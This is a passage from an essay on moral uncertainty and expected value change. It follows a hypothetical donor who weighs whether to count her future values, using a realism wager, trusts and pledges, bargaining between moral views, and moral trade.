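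She might instead change her mind to fit in with new friends, in which case she would learn little about hens from the change. She might also change it because her interests had changed. Enoch suggests that people tend to accept moral judgements that it is in their interest to accept, which may be why the poor tend to believe in the welfare state and the rich in property rights. Suppose the donor will inherit her uncle's egg farm at fifty-five. If she then comes to believe that cages aren't so bad, she has as much reason to suspect her judgement as she would any other farmer's. But people can also learn from a change of interests, as when someone who becomes disabled notices how badly a city treats wheelchair users.

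She may well expect her values to change for a mixture of reasons. Suppose she expects her preferred gift to farm animals to fall from £9,000 to £5,000, and thinks a quarter of the fall would come from arguments she would accept after careful thought. If she goes by her idealised values, she should cut her gift by £1,000 now, to £8,000. A second donor who simply liked giving her future self a weight of one quarter would give the same amount. But the first donor has a reason for her figure, and she would have to change it if she learned more about why people like her change their minds.

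The forum author's conclusion does hold for a simple subjectivist who knows their own mind, expects to learn nothing relevant and doesn't care what their later self will think. That person's present preferences settle whether to count their future values, whether or not those values will be close to the average.

### A wager on realism

Subjectivism may be false. One commenter told the forum author that even a subjectivist should allow for this possibility, and therefore for moral uncertainty of the ordinary kind. The post had tried to deal with the point by discussing a wager, which starts from the premise that if moral realism is false, nothing matters. If *P* is the probability that realism is true, the expected value of an act is

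*P* × (value if realism is true) + (1 − *P*) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever a person does. However small *P* is, then, they should act as if realism were true.

Tomasik's first reaction was that moral realism is too confused to bet on. He compared betting on it to praying to an "Omnibenevolent Square Circle" on the chance that it will do an infinite amount of good. But he accepts that he could be missing something, because most of the world believes in moral facts. In a survey he cites, now well over a decade old, 56.4% of professional philosophers favoured moral realism and 27.7% favoured anti-realism.

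His main reply is that the premise is wrong, because what happens in the world can still matter to people even if there are no moral facts. He adds that modesty about one's own opinions also counts against it. Anti-realists are supposed to take realism seriously because many intelligent people believe it, but most anti-realists are also intelligent, and they think that things matter anyway. Anyone modest enough to give realism some probability should give this view some too, so the second term is not zero.

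Tomasik also doubts that people care about the moral truth as such. He thinks that if it turned out to require eating live babies, they would regard it as evil. Jacy Reese replied that moral realism is by definition about what people should worry about. Tomasik grants that one can define it that way, but thinks that definition has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by morality.

The forum author tries a different reply, meant to work even if the premise is true. They find realism so hard to comprehend that they see no reason to prefer one version of it to another. Utilitarians think happiness is good, but an "anti-utilitarianism" on which happiness is bad could equally well be true. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and so does every other pair of opposing theories.

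Another commenter objected that utilitarianism is at least slightly more likely than its opposite, simply because more people believe it. Even a slight difference is enough to revive the wager. Suppose the donor gives realism a 5% chance. If it is true, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the health charity is better by 10 points and a 40% chance that the animal charity is better by 10. By her own values the animal charity is better by 6. If nothing matters without realism, the animal charity's overall advantage is

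0.05 × (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10) + 0.95 × 0 = −0.1,

and she should switch to the health charity for the sake of a tenth of a point. If her own values still count when realism is false, the advantage is

−0.1 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.6,

and she should carry on as she is. She is therefore much safer with Tomasik's reply than with the forum author's. She isn't completely safe, because, as Tomasik points out, different views of what is valuable have no definite exchange rate. If she thought the stakes were a hundred times higher under realism, the total would be −10 + 5.7 = −4.3, and she should switch after all.

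The cancelling claim is easiest to defend if people have no access to moral facts. Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that evolution has strongly influenced what people value, and that realists cannot easily explain why the results would match moral facts that hold independently of anyone's attitudes. If what people value is unconnected to moral facts, the popularity of utilitarianism is no evidence for it. But someone who allows even a small chance that people can detect moral facts should think happiness is more likely to be good than bad. They should also give popular moral opinions some extra credence, so the wager would tend to move them towards average human morality, as the author expected future values to do.

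### How much should doubt about subjectivism change?

Lukas Gloor thinks the answer depends partly on whether a person already has moral convictions. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he compares complete moral views to mountains. Someone in fog cannot tell whether there is one mountain ahead or several. Moral realism is true if there is only one, but if there are several, people can reasonably choose different ones.

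Gloor thinks the wager works for someone who seems to see several mountains and feels drawn to none in particular, because they lose nothing by continuing to look in case there is really only one. The donor, however, has already chosen her mountain. If she went back to having no opinion about hens, she would give up something she cares about, which Gloor thinks would be as bad as missing the moral truth. In his view, a conviction consists of features of moral questions that a person finds compelling enough to organise their life around, whether or not realism is true. Realism is true if everybody else would find the same features compelling, and false otherwise. For the donor, little besides this agreement depends on whether realism is true.

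He concludes that someone with a low credence in realism has only a correspondingly weak reason to trust further reflection more. Suppose the donor would give farm animals £9,000 if she were sure of simple subjectivism. If she were sure of realism, she would give £8,000, because she thinks a quarter of her predicted change would come from good arguments. If she thinks realism has a 10% chance of being true and divides her money in proportion, she will give £8,900.

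This relies on Gloor's account of realism, on which moral truth depends on what everyone would find compelling. Many realists think moral facts would hold even if nobody ever found them compelling, and they would not accept that the donor's convictions are worth the same whether or not they are true. Gloor rejects a separate wager for this kind of realism, partly because he thinks it begs the question. Someone who found the wager more persuasive might let a 10% chance of realism change their giving by much more than £100. But they would still need a reason to think the change should favour their future values.

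## How should someone act who expects their moral values to change?

Suppose the donor has £10,000 in savings, besides the £10,000 she gives each year, and plans to give it away when she is sixty. She expects to care less about hens by then. She has four main options. She could give the money to the animal charity now. She could bind her older self, for instance by putting the money in a trust that may spend it only on farm animals. She could leave it in the bank and decide later. Or she could split it, setting aside part for hens and leaving the rest for whatever she cares about at sixty.

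The right policy depends on why her future values might count. If her later opinion is evidence about what she should value, she should keep her options open, because she won't have that evidence until she is sixty. If her older self has a claim on the money, she should share it. If she needs her older self's cooperation, she should look for a plan she can accept at both ages, which will often mean sharing too. If she gives her future values no weight, she should give now or bind herself, whichever helps hens more.

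Even then she may want some flexibility, since she doesn't know which campaigns will work best in twenty years. A trust deed could name farm animals as the cause and let the trustees choose the charity. The trustees could then act on new evidence about campaigns, and the money would still go to farm animals if her values changed.

### How much is it worth paying to bind oneself?

Suppose there is a 40% chance that at sixty she will divert the fund to a cause she now values at 0.4 as much per pound. (The surveys of value change suggest that the four chances in five she started with were too many.) By her present values, the unbound fund is worth

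0.6 × £10,000 + 0.4 × 0.4 × £10,000 = £7,600.

A trust certain to spend everything on farm animals would be worth £10,000 minus its cost, so it is worth having if it costs less than £2,400, or 24% of the fund.

That 24% is the 40% chance that she diverts the money multiplied by the 60% of its value that would be lost if she did. If she thought the other cause nine-tenths as good, binding herself would be worth only 4% of the fund, and the lawyer might cost more than that. If she feared spending the money on a new kitchen, which would do nothing for hens, binding herself would be worth 40%.

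Giving the money away today also prevents diversion and needs no lawyer, but she loses whatever she would have gained by waiting. A loss of 24% over twenty years is about 1.4% a year. If drift is her only worry, she should wait as long as the good her savings can do for hens grows faster than that. It might if her investments earn 3% a year after inflation and campaigns cost no more than they do now, but it might not if parliament is about to vote on cages and the best chance to help hens is this year. If she can set up a trust for £500, she can have the investment returns without the risk of drift, so drift is a reason to give now only when a binding arrangement is expensive or unreliable.

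### What if she would have better reasons?

So far she has treated diversion as a loss. Suppose instead that she would divert the money only because she had learned something, such as that hens feel much less than she thinks. In that case the other cause would really be the better one, and a pound spent on hens would do only 0.4 times as much good as a pound spent on it. The unbound fund is then worth the full £10,000, because her older self will send it wherever it does most good. The trust would go on paying for hens even if she had learned better, so it is worth

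0.6 × £10,000 + 0.4 × 0.4 × £10,000 = £7,600.

The two figures are now reversed, so she should refuse the trust even if it is free and be willing to pay up to £2,400 to get out of one.

She will probably think her reasons for diverting the money could be good or bad. Suppose that if she diverts it, there is a one in four chance that her reasons will be good. The trust is then worth £9,400 and the unbound fund £8,200, so she should pay for the trust only if it costs less than about 13% of the fund. If she thinks good and bad reasons are equally likely, both options are worth £8,800, so she should not pay anything for the trust.

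A trust can also allow for both possibilities. She could instruct the trustees to release the money if she gives them reasons that would persuade a well-informed person who still cared about hens. Fatigue would not pass this test, but a discovery about hens' nervous systems might. Parfit's young Russian made no such exception when he told his wife to refuse no matter what he said.

### Moral views that own property

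If she decides to share the fund, she has to work out how large each self's share should be and what each self may do with it. Philosophers have studied a similar problem about moral theories. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, written during a 2022 fellowship at the Happier Lives Institute, Lloyd imagines a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She is 60% confident in a moral theory that favours global health and 40% confident in one that favours future generations. Lloyd thinks the banker should split the money 60–40. The rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness gives this answer only by coincidence. If each theory implies that a dollar does five times as much good when given to the cause that theory favours, the rule requires her to give everything to global health.

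To decide the split, Lloyd imagines one person for each theory. Each person is certain that their theory is true and owns a share of the money proportional to the banker's confidence in that theory. They can spend their shares as they like or trade with one another. The banker should do whatever they would together do after making all the deals they wanted.

Some of these deals cover spending at different times. To make one of Lloyd's examples concrete, suppose someone is equally confident in two moral views and has 100 units of money to spend now and another 100 in twenty years. On one view, the most important cause is a bill before parliament this year. On the other, it is a vaccine that will need funding later. A food bank needs money at both times. On each view, a unit is worth 10 if spent on that view's preferred cause, 2 if spent on the food bank and 1 if spent on the other view's preferred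 cause. If the money is divided equally between the views both times, half goes to the food bank each time, because only one of the preferred causes needs funding then. The total is 750 on either view. Under a deal to spend everything on the bill now and everything on the vaccine later, the total is 1,100 on either view.

If she changes her mind before the vaccine needs its money, Lloyd thinks the old deal no longer binds her, because it would be wrong for "the dead hand of her past credences" to govern her. At each choice, she should work out what the owners would have agreed if she had always been as confident in each view as she is now. He treats new evidence the same way. In another of his examples, the owners make a deal about 100 units that have only a 20% chance of arriving, and they agree to give about 75 of them to one view's favourite. If the money does arrive, Lloyd thinks she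 should follow the deal they would have made had they known it was coming, which gives that favourite only about 55.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, keep the idea of ownership but choose between deals using the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the parties' gains and selects the deal with the largest product. A deal in which two parties gain 4 each (a product of 16) beats one in which they gain 2 and 6 (a product of 12). Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already modelled a morally uncertain person as a group of bargainers, but without initially giving each bargainer a share of the money.

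### Can the donor bargain with her older self?

Lloyd doesn't apply his approach to a person's successive selves. The owners in it represent theories that one person takes seriously at the same time, and each owner's share depends on how likely she thinks that theory is to be true. A subjectivist has no such probability for her older self's values, so the donor would need another basis for the shares and would face the same choices as when setting weights for an average.

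If the donor could settle the shares, bargaining would have the advantage over averaging that she would not need to put the two selves' feelings on a common scale. As Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, multiplying all of one party's scores by ten does not change the Nash solution. When she averaged her scores, a cruel older self could change her whole decision by hating hens strongly enough. With a 30% share of the fund, that self would control £3,000 however strong its hatred was. But it might threaten to spend the £3,000 on making hens suffer, and she would have to buy it off, so she has good reason not to give it a share.

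Trading with an older self is harder than trading between moral theories because the two selves act at different times. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate trade between theories with Jane, who is equally torn between a theory on which more births are better and one on which fewer are better. If she divides her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, her gifts cancel out. On both theories, buying malaria nets is better than doing nothing, so she should spend all her savings on nets.

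The donor could be in a similar position if she comes to side with the farmers. Suppose she will give £10,000 at forty and again at sixty. By her present values, a gift to the campaign against cages scores 10, a gift to the farmers' lobby −10 and a gift to the health charity 3. At sixty she would score the campaign −10, the lobby 10 and the health charity 3. If she supports whichever side she agrees with at the time, the total is 0 by both sets of values. If she gives to the health charity both times, the total is 6 by both.

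But suppose she gives to the health charity at forty, and at sixty pays the farmers anyway. The total is then −7 by her present values and 13 by her later ones. Jane doesn't have this problem because she makes all her gifts at once. Under Lloyd's rule about past credences, the older donor would even seem to be free of the deal if she had no confidence left in the view that hens matter.

The donor could prevent this by committing both sums to the health charity while she is still forty. But if she can do that, she could also commit both sums to the campaign, which she would much prefer by her present values. She has a reason to choose the compromise only if she thinks her older self has a claim to be treated fairly. Bargaining can help her decide what would be fair, but it doesn't give her a reason to be fair.

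### Pledges, funds and trusts

Kaczmarek and colleagues think people should bargain only over plans they can decide on now, and nobody can decide now how to act for the rest of their life. A binding device at least lets the donor make one later decision in advance, though the common devices differ in what they bind her to.

| Where she puts the money | Could she spend it on herself at sixty? | Could she give it to another cause? |
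|---|---|---|
| Savings account | Yes | Yes |
| Savings account, with a pledge to give | Only by breaking the pledge | Yes |
| Donor-advised fund | No | Yes |
| Trust for farm animals | No | Only if the deed allows it |
| Animal charity, today | No | No |

A donor-advised fund is an account held by a charity. The donor gives up the money for good, usually gets tax relief straight away, and later recommends which charities should receive it. This suits someone who fears becoming less generous but trusts her later judgement about causes, though it does little for a donor who mainly fears that she will stop caring about hens. It is hard to tell whether such funds increase giving overall, since people who open one have usually already decided to give.

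There is better evidence about pledges. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give effectively, asks them to pledge at least 10% of their income to whichever organisations they think will do most good with it. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, reports that only about 30% of pledgers are recording donations five years after they start. Those who continue give about as much as before, so average giving falls mainly because people stop. (A commenter on the organisation's summary notes that only 59.4% record a donation even in the first year, so the fall is less steep than it sounds.)

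Some of the others may still be giving, because the pledge does not require anyone to record donations. But when the organisation surveyed pledgers who don't record theirs, it found no clear sign that most of them were giving. The *EA Survey 2018 Series* also examined the reported income and donations of about 400 non-student members. The figures for around 40% of them were inconsistent with keeping the pledge.

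None of this shows how much the pledge itself achieves. In the same survey, members gave more than non-members, both in total and as a share of income, but generous people are more likely to sign a pledge. Whitfield estimates that the average pledger gives about $100,000 between signing and retirement, and that the organisation's own contribution is worth about $15,000 to highly effective charities. The smaller figure excludes what pledgers would have given anyway, which Whitfield estimated by surveying them, though they may not know. The organisation's previous evaluation had found that average giving stayed level or rose over time, so these estimates can change a lot with new data and methods.

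The donor could also try to prevent the change, perhaps by spending more evenings with animal campaigners. At sixty she would probably be glad she had, but her later approval is a poor reason to do it, as it was for Harman's fourteen-year-old. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses the same objection to judging nudges (ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options) by whether people approve of them afterwards.

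### Cooperating with people who disagree

*Why I Don't Account for Moral Uncertainty* closes with a remark about cooperating with people whose values differ from one's own, but doesn't give the reasons for it. One reason is that people who work against each other waste money. If the donor gives £1,000 to the campaign against cages and her neighbour gives £1,000 to the farmers' lobby, the two gifts may cancel out. If both think the health charity does some good, giving it the £2,000 instead would be better by both their standards. Kaczmarek and colleagues trace this idea to Toby Ord, who calls such deals moral trade.

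People whose aims merely differ can also gain by trading. Suppose the donor has a colleague who cares about malaria and often eats chicken. She would give up to £300 to a malaria charity if he stopped eating chicken for a year, and he would stop for a donation of as little as £100. If they agree on £200, both do better by their own values. She can make this deal even if she is certain that he is wrong about hens and never expects to agree with him.

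Such deals have their own difficulties. The colleague may have been about to give up chicken anyway, or may eat it when she isn't there. If word got round that she paid people to stop, others might claim to eat more chicken than they do. These problems are smaller among people who deal with one another often, because someone who cheats loses the chance of later deals. A person known for keeping her word will also find more people willing to help her with things they care little about.

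Cooperation may also bring the donor's giving closer to average human morality, since most people she deals with will care more about patients than hens. But she would get something for the hens in return, and she could stop if the others broke the agreement.
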